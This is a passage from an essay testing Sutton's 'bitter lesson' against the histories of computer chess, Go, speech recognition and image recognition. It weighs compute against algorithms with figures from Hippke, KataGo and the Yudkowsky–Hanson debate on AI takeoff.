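| Oil exploration at BP | success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% |

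The figures range from 49% to 94% overall. The protein figure rests on only five models because the rest of the roughly 200 papers did not give enough detail to estimate their compute. Thompson and colleagues calculated the oil figure after removing the trend of wells becoming harder to find. In all five fields, compute had to grow exponentially for performance to rise at a steady rate.

Two quantities that both rise for sixty years will correlate even if neither causes the other. Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers in these fields have tested the effect directly, for instance by running a weather model for longer and checking whether the forecast improves. They also repeated their analysis on changes from one observation to the next. In Go the effect held up fairly well, with a gain of 209 points for each tenfold increase in compute and 24% of the variation explained. In chess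 it fell to 93 points and 3%. They note that this is a harsh test, since programmers may need time to take advantage of a new machine, but the result still makes the 88% much less convincing as a measure of the effect of compute alone.

### A modern program on an old computer

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke investigated how slow a computer could be and still play chess at Kasparov's level with modern software. A hardware overhang exists when there is already enough compute for a task but the algorithms are not yet good enough.

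The test used Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016 whose evaluation function was still written by hand. It played about 10,000 simulated matches against slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older programs. Hippke limited how many positions each copy could search and worked out which old processors would have run at that speed. At 68 million instructions a second, Stockfish 8's rating fell to 2,850, the same as Kasparov's. An Intel 486 from 1994 ran about 70 million. On this estimate, a desktop computer on sale three years before Deep Blue's victory could have matched the world champion.

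The test only simulated a 486, and it gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of in machines of that type. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) replaced the general speed ratings with speeds recorded for Stockfish on old processors. This moved the date from 1994 to 1997, which he thought was closer to reality. Ordinary PC programs of the time didn't reach Kasparov's level until about 2006, so better software was still worth roughly ten years of hardware progress.

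The second post also gives Stockfish 8's rating at thirteen search sizes, which allows a rough comparison with Deep Blue. Stockfish 8 needed about 80,000 positions a move to reach 2,850 points. At 126 million positions a second, Deep Blue would examine about 23 billion in a three-minute move, more than 250,000 times as many. Even if nine-tenths of that work was wasted because the chips were hard to coordinate, the ratio would still exceed 25,000. These figures also suggest that 1997 may be too late a date, since a 386 processor from 1989 ran Stockfish 8 at about 1,000 positions a second, or 180,000 in three minutes. The exact year is uncertain because ratings from games between computers don't convert neatly into ratings against people, but the conversion can't explain so large a reduction in search.

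### Why both results can be true

A better program can save that much compute, yet compute still explains 88% of the progress because chess programmers got faster machines and better methods over the same decades. Suppose that, each time compute rose tenfold, the extra speed added 120 points and new methods added another 120. A line fitted to compute alone would rise 240 points per tenfold increase and explain nearly all the variation, although compute had produced only half the gain. In general, if speed adds *b* points per tenfold increase in compute, and methods that arrive in the same period add *k*, the fitted slope is *b* + *k*.

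Thompson and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the share they assign to compute implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it. They also cite the 486 test. The 88% measures how well compute predicts strength, not how much of the progress faster hardware would have produced with 1957 software.

Running the same program on faster hardware separates the effect of compute from that of better software. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, did this with Rebel 6, a strong program of the mid-1990s that was rated 2,415 on a 90-megahertz Pentium. On a modern server, Rebel could examine nearly 200 times as many positions per move. It played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drawing 18 and losing the rest. From this result Hippke calculated a rating of about 2,689, a gain of 274 points. The line that Thompson and colleagues fitted predicts a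 gain of about 550 points for the same increase in compute, so with its software unchanged, Rebel gained roughly half as much as predicted.

Hippke concluded that hardware accounted for 23% of the gap between Rebel on its old machine and Stockfish 13 on a new one, and algorithms for 77%. Over the eight years between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, he put the share of algorithms at 50% to 70%. He also warned against treating any such percentage as fixed, and a combination of his measurements illustrates why. The figure for Stockfish 8 at 90,000 positions lies between two of his measured points:

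| | 90,000 positions a move | 17.5 million positions a move |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 |
| Stockfish 8 | about 2,870 | 3,302 |

The total improvement from the top left to the bottom right is 887 points. Faster hardware adds 274 points (31%) if it comes before the better program, and about 430 (49%) if it comes after. Stockfish gains more from extra compute than Rebel does, so part of the improvement depends on having both the hardware and the program. This supports a modest version of Sutton's argument, that the best designs are those that make good use of more compute, but not the common summary that compute accounts for nearly all the improvement.

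### Stockfish's neural network

For more than twenty years after Deep Blue, the top programs that ran on ordinary processors still relied on evaluations that people had written and tuned. In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, adapting a design first used in shogi (Japanese chess). The program still used a form of alpha-beta search. Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation* reports a gain of about 93 Elo points in 60,000 fast games and 89 in 40,000 somewhat longer games.

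Stockfish's neural network had 10.5 million parameters, and the program had to run it tens of millions of times a second. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) explains how this was possible. For each player, the network receives a list of 41,024 yes-or-no entries. A typical entry records whether that player's king is on one particular square while a certain piece is on another. The first layer turns each list into 256 numbers, and three much smaller layers, with 17,500 parameters in total, turn the combined 512 numbers into a single score.

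Almost all the parameters are in the first layer, but most moves change only two entries in each list. Instead of recalculating the layer, the program subtracts the 256 numbers for the piece's old square and adds the 256 for its new one. A capture needs one more subtraction, and only a king move requires a larger update. Stockfish still slowed from about 100 million positions a second to 50 million, but its more accurate evaluations more than made up for the lost speed.

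The developers kept the handwritten evaluation for a while, eventually using it only in lopsided positions where speed mattered more than accuracy. They removed it in July 2023. In a message about the change, reposted in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023), they wrote that it was probably the best evaluation of its kind and made up roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code. Removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by about 2 Elo points in each of three tests of 100,000 games. The first official release without it was Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024. According to Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases*, the old evaluation is about 250 points weaker than the network.

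This is a clearer example of the bitter lesson than Deep Blue, because learned parameters directly replaced expert knowledge that people had refined for years. The human contribution has moved to designing the network's inputs. People still choose which relationships on the board to represent, and training determines how much each one counts. In 2026, Stockfish 18 added inputs for pieces under threat, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns.

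The change also shows that a program can have compact source code without being compact as a whole. Stockfish's developers deleted a quarter of its source code, but the finished program now depends on millions of learned numbers, whereas Deep Blue had about 8,000 pattern values.

Training also took far more compute than one would guess from the finished program. The first network learned from positions that the older Stockfish had scored by deep search, using its handwritten evaluation. cp4space notes that producing such scores takes orders of magnitude more compute than training the network on them. Later versions learned from Leela Chess Zero, a program with a much larger network that trained on millions of games against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero had done. For Stockfish 19, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network. A laptop can run Stockfish,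 but it could not have produced the training data in any reasonable time.

### Compute at first success and compute needed

Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so its hardware sets an upper limit on the compute needed to do so, but it is weak evidence about the minimum. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the computers used for top-level chess peaked around the Kasparov matches and then fell, as programmers turned to cheaper systems. Stockfish's developers now describe it as stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. A forecaster in 1997 who assumed that world-class chess required Deep Blue's 480 chips would have overestimated the requirement by a factor of thousands.

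How far this applies to AGI depends on whether general intelligence leaves as much room for better algorithms as chess does. A commenter on Hippke's first post pointed out that adding two numbers never had a hardware overhang, because the first sensible method is nearly as good as any other. The commenter also described most of the progress since Deep Blue as small tricks specific to chess. Chess has exact rules and a clear result, so developers can test almost any change by playing enough games. Few of the tasks that an AGI would have to do are so easy to score, so comparable reductions in compute may take longer to find. But if any such reductions are possible, the first AGI will use more compute than AGI needs.

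Chess history is less encouraging for anyone who expects a small team with modest hardware to reach AGI first. Deep Blue, an expensive machine, beat Kasparov in 1997, and a program that needed far less computing power came years later, developed with the help of much faster computers. Stockfish's developers tested the new evaluation in 60,000 games on single processor cores. At about half a minute a game, that is three weeks of work for one core. On a computer a thousand times slower, roughly the speed of a 486, the same test would take 57 years. A 486 could perhaps have run a program as good as Kasparov in 1994, but a programmer with only a 486 would have had great difficulty finding it.

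## Go: AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and what they were taken to show

Go is the second of Sutton's histories, and it restarted the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 board, capture stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board at the end. For eighteen years after Deep Blue's victory, no program could beat a professional on the full board without a head start.

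### Why chess methods failed

A chess player has about 35 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 80 moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures of about 250 and 150 for Go. Alpha-beta pruning can't make up for so many choices. With 250 moves at every turn, a search 12 plies deep must score about 2 × 250^6, or 5 × 10^14, positions even in the best case. A machine as fast as Deep Blue would need four weeks for that search, but only seven seconds if there were 30 moves at every turn.

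Scoring the positions was just as hard. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting pieces, but the stones in Go are all alike. A stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may not become clear until many moves later. Most researchers thought nobody could write a good evaluation function for Go.

From 2006, programmers avoided the problem with Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays a position out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves, counts the wins, and runs more simulations of the moves that win most often. Such programs reached the level of a strong amateur using handwritten patterns and statistics from expert games.

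### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, added two neural networks to this search. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the search can skip most of them. A value network estimates who will win, so the search doesn't have to rely entirely on playing games out.

DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves in 160,000 games by strong players on an online server. It predicted 57% of them correctly, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. The network then played against older copies of itself, and training made its winning moves more likely. Finally, the value network learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play. An earlier attempt used complete human games, in which neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share a result, and it failed because the network memorised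 the results. The three stages of training took about a month on 50 graphics processors (GPUs).

People also supplied some knowledge of Go. The policy network received 48 grids of information about the board, including how close each group was to capture and whether a "ladder", a long forced chase, would succeed. These extra inputs helped only a little, as accuracy fell from 57.0% to 55.7% when the network received just the stones and the recent moves.

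In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil, running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. It examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had, but it still needed a lot of computation, because running its networks on one position takes several orders of magnitude more computation than a traditional evaluation. In March 2016 a later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. It used 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own chips for neural networks.

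### One training cycle of AlphaGo Zero

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described a successor in 2017 that learned without any human games. AlphaGo Zero has a single network, which starts with random parameters and improves by repeating four steps:

1. **Network.** The input is 17 grids that show both players' stones over the last eight positions and whose turn it is. The output is a probability *p* for each of 362 moves (361 points and a pass) and a value *v* between −1 and 1 for the expected result.
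2. **Tree search.** Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows the most promising moves until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average value of every move on the way there.
3. **Self-play.** The program plays both sides, choosing moves that the search visited often. At the end, the rules determine the winner. For every position, the program stores the share of visits each move received, *π*, and the eventual result, *z*. One cycle produces 25,000 games.
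4. **Update.** Training draws positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network so that *v* moves closer to *z* and *p* moves closer to *π*. After every 1,000 adjustments, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55%.

In the search, the most promising move is the one with the highest total of

```
Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)
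```

*Q* is the average value found after that move so far, *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is its number of visits, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has made 100 visits in total. Move A has *Q* = 0.10, *P* = 0.5 and 80 visits, so its total is 0.16. Move B looks worse, with *Q* = 0 and *P* = 0.1, but it has had only 4 visits, so its total is 0.20 and the search tries it next. If B's average does not improve, its total falls below A's after a few more visits and the search returns to A.

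The update in step 4 reduces this quantity:

```
loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + (a small penalty on large parameters)
```

The cycle works because the network plays much better with the search than without it, so the search gives it better moves to copy. The improved network then makes the next search better. At the end of the longer training run, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with the search.

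| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 days | 40 days |
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Parameters, calculated from the layer sizes | about 23 million | about 46 million |
| Match result | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. It had the same network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it was first trained on human games and kept the hand-designed input features.

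AlphaGo Zero played its matches on one machine with four TPUs, which people sometimes mistake for the hardware used to train it. The network updates alone used 64 GPUs, and self-play took far more hardware. At 0.4 seconds a move and about 200 moves a game, one machine would need about 12 years to play all 4.9 million games. To finish in three days, DeepMind would have needed about 1,500 machines, if each played one game at a time.

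### What people still supplied

AlphaGo Zero started without any strategy, but its designers gave it:

- the rules, which the search uses to work out what each move leads to and who has won
- the shape of the board, since the network reads its input as a 19 × 19 image
- the symmetries of Go, since a position is worth the same after a rotation or reflection
- the search method, with settings that an automatic procedure had tuned
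- the network type, a residual network, which researchers had developed for recognising images

Only the first three items on this short list concern Go. The designers even let the program fill in its own groups' vital spaces, a disastrous kind of move that all earlier programs ruled out. The program rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to play new variations more often. It learned to handle ladders, one of the first things a human beginner learns, only late in training.

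DeepMind soon shortened the list. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which left out the symmetries because chess and shogi don't have them. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi separately, with almost the same settings. It beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 games to 40, and against Stockfish at chess it won 28 games and drew 72. Its self-play ran on 5,000 TPUs. MuZero (2019) looked ahead using a model of the game it had learned, instead of the rules. It played about as well as AlphaZero and also learned 57 Atari video games, though people still told it which moves were legal in the current position and who had won.

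From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero, the amount of Go knowledge that people wrote into the programs fell almost to nothing, which supports the expectation of a short program. The finished programs still contained tens of millions of learned numbers, and training them required a data centre.

### KataGo and the cost of learning Go

In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) investigated how far better design could reduce the computation needed for self-play training. Wu's program, KataGo, also starts from random play and uses no human games. After 19 days on about 27 GPUs, it overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero. KataGo's training took 1.4 GPU-years, about one-fiftieth of ELF's 74. In a match with equal search, KataGo won 239 of 400 games.

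To find out where the savings came from, Wu repeated the first two days of training with one improvement missing each time, and estimated how much longer the program would take to reach the same strength:

| Missing improvement | Increase in training time | Specific to Go? |
|---|---|---|
| Full search on only some moves | 1.37 times | No |
| Forced trials of unlikely moves, with the bad ones removed from the training targets | 1.25 times | No |
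| Layers that combine information from the whole board | 1.60 times | No |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times | No |
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | 1.65 times | Yes |
| Handwritten inputs such as ladders, and small shortcuts at the end of the game | 1.55 times | Yes |

KataGo searches a quarter of its moves thoroughly and plays the rest quickly, so it finishes more games. This helps because each game gives the network only one result to learn from, however carefully the program plays. KataGo also learns to predict who will own each point. This gives more precise feedback than the result alone, because the final ownership shows which part of the board the network misjudged.

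The four general improvements multiply to a factor of 3.6 and the two specific to Go to 2.6, for a combined factor of 9.1. Wu thought the short runs underestimated the total because several improvements became more useful later in training, and attributed some of the remaining difference from ELF to implementation.

KataGo is an exception to the strongest version of the bitter lesson, since knowledge of Go still made learning faster two years after AlphaGo Zero had succeeded with hardly any. But the advantage, a factor of 2.6, is small by Sutton's standards. If the price of compute halves every two years, the same money will buy 2.6 times as much compute in less than three years.

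The savings matter more for the question of how much compute AGI needs. As with Deep Blue, the first success used far more compute than necessary, and within two years about a fiftieth as much was enough. Wu reported that several people had used KataGo's code to train programs from scratch to strong amateur level in a few days on a single GPU. Not all of these savings will carry over to other subjects. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess project modeled most closely on KataGo, but warns that the best way to divide compute between playing games and searching positions may differ from game to game.

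KataGo's developers went on to use more compute. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), later networks had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times the 513 in Wu's original run. More efficient learning let a small group catch up with the 2017 programs, but the strongest program still came from combining the better design with more hardware.

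### Yudkowsky's argument and Hanson's reply

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017), Yudkowsky claimed AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. On his reading, Hanson expected accumulated human knowledge to stop any one AI from improving rapidly in many fields at once. People had spent centuries accumulating knowledge of Go, yet DeepMind's program got better after its designers discarded all of it.

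Yudkowsky also thought Hanson's view implied that no single laboratory should pull far ahead, because each would depend on components from many other companies. AlphaGo Zero was too simple to need such components. If others couldn't copy it, he wrote, the reason was Google's special chips, DeepMind's skill at using published ideas, or both.

The speed struck him most. In two years, Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind hardly bothered with human opponents. Most of his case for foom had rested on AI that improves itself, but this jump came from people improving and simplifying the design. He admitted he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

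Yudkowsky expected the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn everything by playing itself. He answered that people had the same access to the game and still took centuries to learn it. If Hanson's side now wanted to argue that the real world contains facts that are hard for any AI to learn quickly, he asked them to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

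Hanson replied that he had never denied that powerful simple tools exist. Computer science already had many, such as sorting and linear regression, that outperform people at particular tasks across many fields. AlphaGo Zero was a welcome addition, but it only raised the number of such tools from *N* to *N* + 1, and he doubted that it was the last one AGI would need. In his experience, people solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, until managing the complexity becomes the main difficulty. He was asking whether one small system could outdo the rest of the world at a range of tasks as broad as the economy, and a game could provide little evidence about that. He also repeated an estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, which now looks far too long.

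### How well the arguments hold up

Yudkowsky was right about human Go knowledge. AlphaGo Zero learned only from self-play, and DeepMind trained a second network with the same design on human games. The second network predicted 54% of professionals' moves, compared with 49% for AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day of training.

But AlphaGo Zero still needed a great deal of knowledge, which it produced by practising an enormous amount. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post estimated that someone who plays two games a day for sixty years plays about 44,000. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, more than a hundred times as many. The contrast between three days and several centuries is therefore largely due to many machines playing at once. Yudkowsky had expected a well-designed mind to learn from less data than a person needs, and AlphaGo Zero is not an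 example of that.

AlphaGo Zero is a much better example of the earlier argument that there may be a general trick for producing content quickly. Self-play is such a trick, but it requires a perfect simulator and a clear winner. Another commenter pointed out that a Go player can see everything that matters on the board, whereas nobody can work out facts about China without having been there or heard about it from others. This is the assumption Yudkowsky asked his opponents to write down, and it is reasonable. It implies that a machine has to get such facts from somewhere, but not that it must learn them slowly.

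The prediction about laboratories turned out better for Hanson. By early 2019, Facebook, a volunteer project called Leela Zero and Wu had all built superhuman Go programs from DeepMind's published ideas. Wu also borrowed from the work of at least four other groups, which resembles the shared progress Hanson expected.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counts later game-playing programs as evidence for Hanson, on the grounds that neither DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, nor OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, could begin training without human data. Both games hide information from the players and resemble the real world more than Go does. The claim about human data seems right for AlphaStar but doubtful for OpenAI Five, which OpenAI presented as having learned by playing against itself. If it did, harder games do not always require human examples, and the two programs together give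 neither side much support.

### Simple designs and few insights

In his post, Yudkowsky treats a simple architecture as support for his general position, which includes the claim that only a few insights separate existing AI from AGI. But needing few insights is different from having a simple architecture, because a design based on a few insights can still be as complicated as an airliner. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* also finds no clear prediction by Yudkowsky in the original debate that simple architectures would work across many fields.

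A simple design can also depend on many insights. AlphaGo Zero is simpler than AlphaGo, with one main network instead of two and 17 input grids instead of 48, but it came later and required more discoveries. It combined Monte Carlo tree search, deep convolutional networks, residual connections and the idea of training a network on the results of its own search. Its designers worked out what they could remove only after building AlphaGo. AlphaGo Zero's simplicity is therefore weak evidence of how many discoveries AGI still requires.

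Go provides some evidence about how large individual insights are. DeepMind found that switching to a residual network raised AlphaGo's strength by more than 600 Elo points, and that merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. In the historical data Thompson and colleagues analysed, a gain of 1,200 points in Go accompanied an increase in compute of nearly five orders of magnitude. The comparison is rough, but these were clearly large gains from ideas that can each be described in a sentence, as Yudkowsky would expect. KataGo's progress fits Hanson's view better, since it came from six improvements that each saved between 20% and 40% of the training time. Both kinds of progress occurred in the same game within two years, so Go doesn't settle which will matter more for AGI.

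### Hanson's test

A weakness of Hanson's reply is that anyone can describe any success in a narrow field as one more tool, so no number of wins at board games would count against him. But he did say that other evidence could, and that the best evidence is the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad. The human brain is arguably one such system, and AI systems of that kind would eventually provide more evidence. One reader suggested two findings that would favour Yudkowsky: a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform, or AI systems that keep getting more capable over many years without getting more complex. Hanson agreed that this was the most relevant kind of evidence.

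Eighteen months before AlphaGo Zero, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2016) interviewed him about his doubts that AI would take off suddenly. Its notes list the likely complexity of the brain among the topics, so he did not invent this standard to explain away AlphaGo Zero.

Hanson's test is better than Go, but he did not specify which kind of complexity to measure. AlphaGo Zero has short source code but 46 million learned parameters, so whether it counts as simple depends on the measure. A broad system could have the same combination, as large language models do, and then Yudkowsky could cite the short program as support for his view, while Hanson could cite the vast learned content for his.

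## Speech and image recognition: how much human design remained

Sutton's other two histories are of speech recognition and computer vision. A Go program can generate its own training games, but a program that recognises speech or photographs has to learn from recordings and pictures, which people usually have to transcribe or label. Speech and vision are therefore better tests of how far data can replace human design.

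### Harpy and the DARPA programme

In 1971 the US defence research agency DARPA (then called ARPA) began a five-year programme to build machines that could understand connected speech. It set the targets in advance: a vocabulary of 1,000 words, errors of meaning below 10%, and about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech. Statistical methods eventually beat methods that relied on knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract, but they did not win this competition, contrary to Sutton's account.

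The only system that clearly met the targets in 1976 was Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre wrote as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. People gave Harpy a grammar of permitted sentences and rules for how sounds change where two words meet. A program then compiled this knowledge into a single network:

1. It turned the grammar into a network of words, in which every path from start to finish was a permitted sentence. In a tiny example grammar, "please" could lead only to "help" or "show".
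2. It replaced each word with a smaller network of its possible pronunciations.
3. It applied the rules for word boundaries wherever two words met.

The finished network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. To recognise a sentence, Harpy cut the recording into short segments, compared them with stored templates of sounds, and looked for the path through the network that matched best. It followed many paths at once and, after each segment, dropped those that scored much worse than the best one. With this method, called beam search, Harpy usually examined only about 3% of the nodes.

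| System | Words possible at each point, on average | Errors of meaning | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 33 | 9% | 85 |
| System Development Corporation | 105 | 76% | 92 |
| HWIM (Bolt Beranek and Newman) | 196 | 56% | 500 |

The most accurate system used the least computation, although only Harpy and Hearsay-II are directly comparable, because they shared a grammar and test data. Raj Reddy, who led the group that built both, called speech one of the few areas of AI in which adding knowledge had made programs both faster and more accurate, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. Sutton's account would suggest the opposite.

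The statistical entrant was Dragon, which James Baker, another Carnegie Mellon student, demonstrated in 1974. Reddy reported that it got 51% of sentences wrong over a range of tasks, compared with 69% for the older Hearsay-I, but ran five to ten times more slowly. The 1976 results don't support Jelinek's recollection, in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), that Dragon was clearly the best system in the programme.

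The two sides were also less separate than Sutton implies. Harpy borrowed Dragon's single network but dropped its probabilities. According to Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), Harpy also learned pronunciations and sound templates semi-automatically from recordings. Harpy probably beat Hearsay-II partly because its compiled network took little computation to search, so it could keep more possibilities open before discarding any. Its success is therefore evidence for search, but through knowledge that people had mostly written down.

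### Hidden Markov models and IBM

Dragon used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the audible result of a process that nobody can observe directly. A drastically simplified model of the word "two" works like this:

1. The program cuts the recording into slices of a hundredth of a second and labels each slice. Suppose there are only two labels, hiss and hum.
2. The word has two hidden states, T and then OO. The speaker starts in T. After each slice, the speaker stays in T with probability 0.6 or moves to OO with probability 0.4, and then remains there until the word ends.
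3. In T, a slice is a hiss with probability 0.8 and a hum with probability 0.2. In OO, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9.
4. The recording contains hiss, hiss, hum. The program calculates the probability of every route that ends in OO and adds them together.

```
T, T, OO:     0.8 × (0.6 × 0.8) × (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.138
T, OO, OO:    0.8 × (0.4 × 0.1) × (1.0 × 0.9) = 0.029
total for "two"                               = 0.167
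```

The word "ooh", which has only the OO state, gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, so "two" fits the sound about 19 times better.

The system learns these probabilities from a large set of recordings, so nobody has to set them by hand. Training starts with rough values and uses them to estimate which state produced each slice of the recordings. It then counts how often each state went with each label, uses the results as the new values, and repeats. After each round, the recordings are at least as probable under the model as they were before.

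Jelinek led the speech group that IBM set up in 1972. IBM had worried that demand for more powerful computers might dry up, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would need a lot of computing. The group attended DARPA's meetings but did not compete. It looked for the sentence *W* that best explained a recording *A*:

```
best W = argmax  P(A | W) × P(W)
```

Hidden Markov models supply the first term, the probability of the sound given the words. A language model supplies the second, the probability that someone would say those words. Even if the language model made "ooh" ten times as likely as "two" at that point in the sentence, "two" would still score higher, at 0.167 to 0.09.

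IBM's language model estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it, by counting triples in the company's correspondence. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion triples, most of which never occur in any sample, so the model also used the counts of pairs and single words. A linguist had promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did. Adding the parts of speech of the preceding words did not help, although the group had been sure that grammar would beat such crude counting. By 1984 the group's system, Tangora, could transcribe speech with a 5,000-word vocabulary in roughly real time if the speaker paused between words and had first trained it on their own voice.

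People still wrote one important part of Tangora, the pronunciation dictionary, which spelled each word using a set of about 50 basic sounds. "Table" became T EI B L. The pronunciation of a basic sound changes with its neighbours, so IBM later modelled each one together with the sounds before and after it. That gives 125,000 combinations, and the group merged similar ones automatically. The dictionary specified the sounds in each word, and the program learned in training what those sounds were like.

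Reddy had led the work on Harpy, and Baker the work on Dragon. Decades later, Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, named statistical learning, supported by computers and data, as the main cause of progress since 1976. By then, developers trained their systems on thousands of hours of speech and trillions of words of text. This supports Sutton's account of the long run. But Baker's company also spent fifteen years on a dictation program for desktop computers, and Huang and colleagues attribute its success mostly to simpler, more efficient algorithms.

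### The end of the pronunciation dictionary

Until about 2010, the best recognisers described each slice of sound with measurements that researchers had designed, partly modelled on human hearing. Researchers first switched to deep neural networks (networks with many layers) for matching these measurements to sounds, then trained the networks to work from a simpler record of the sound's frequencies. These systems still used the hidden Markov models and the dictionary.

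In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues from four research groups compared the older method with a deep network on recorded telephone conversations. The older method got 27.4% of words wrong after training on 309 hours of speech, and 18.6% after about 2,000 hours. The deep network got 18.5% wrong after training on only the 309 hours. Changing the method therefore reduced errors about as much as using more than six times as much data, so progress in speech recognition did not come only from collecting more recordings.

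Baidu's Deep Speech (2014) dropped the pronunciation dictionary, and nobody has to define the basic sounds for it. It is end-to-end, meaning that one network converts sound to text without separate handmade stages. For each slice of audio, the network gives a probability to every letter and to a blank. A simple rule merges repeated letters and removes blanks, so C, C, blank, A, A, T becomes CAT. Training raises the total probability of all the sequences that reduce to the correct transcript, much as a hidden Markov model adds up the probabilities of all the routes through a word.

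| System | Speech used for training | Words wrong | Handmade knowledge of language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, 1976 | about 20 sentences per speaker | 3% (1,011-word task) | grammar, boundary rules, some pronunciations |
| Deep network with hidden Markov model, 2012 | 309 hours | 18.5% (telephone conversations) | pronunciation dictionary |
| Deep Speech, 2014 | 2,300 hours | 16.0% (a harder set of conversations) | almost none |
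| OpenAI's Whisper, 2022 | 680,000 hours | 2.7% (clearly read audiobooks) | almost none |
| NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, 2025 | 234,000 hours | 5.6% (average of eight English tests) | almost none |

The tests vary in difficulty from row to row, so the error rates don't form a trend. Harpy's 3% came from a task whose grammar ruled out nearly everything a person might say.

Speech recognition systems still used pronunciation dictionaries written by hand when they began to roughly match human transcribers on a test of telephone conversations. In 2017 Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.1% on that test with such a system, about the rate IBM had measured for professional transcribers. End-to-end networks took over afterwards, but they also retain some human design. Whisper's input spaces out frequencies roughly as the human ear does, and its designers chose the architecture.

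The finished systems contain a lot of knowledge. The study group behind the DARPA programme had recommended six levels of it, from acoustics up to meaning. Whisper learned what it needed from recordings and stores it in about 1.5 billion parameters. Canary-Qwen joins a speech network to a language model that had already learned from text. As in chess and Go, learned content has replaced almost all the handmade knowledge.

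### SIFT, convolution and AlexNet

In vision, Sutton's examples of abandoned knowledge include SIFT, a method that David Lowe introduced in 1999 for describing small patches of an image. It finds points that stand out from their surroundings at some scale, such as corners and blobs, and the main direction in which brightness changes around each one. It measures brightness changes relative to that direction, so a tilted object gives the same result as an upright one. It divides the area around the point into a 4 × 4 grid and records how strongly brightness changes in eight directions in each cell. This gives 128 numbers, which it rescales to reduce the effect of lighting.

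Lowe chose every step, and nothing in the description was learned. Object-recognition programs used learning only afterwards, to find which collections of these numbers indicated a bicycle or a dog.

A convolutional network learns its own descriptions of images, but its design also contains knowledge about them. It slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture, multiplying the weights by the pixels underneath at each position and adding up the results. This design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The first layer of AlexNet, the network that made the method famous, has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, or about 35,000 parameters. A layer with the same inputs and outputs but without those assumptions would need more than 40 billion.

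Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Entrants had 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among a program's first five guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on handmade features. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, and a single network had an error rate of about 18%. Each network had 60 million parameters and took five or six days to train on two gaming graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each.

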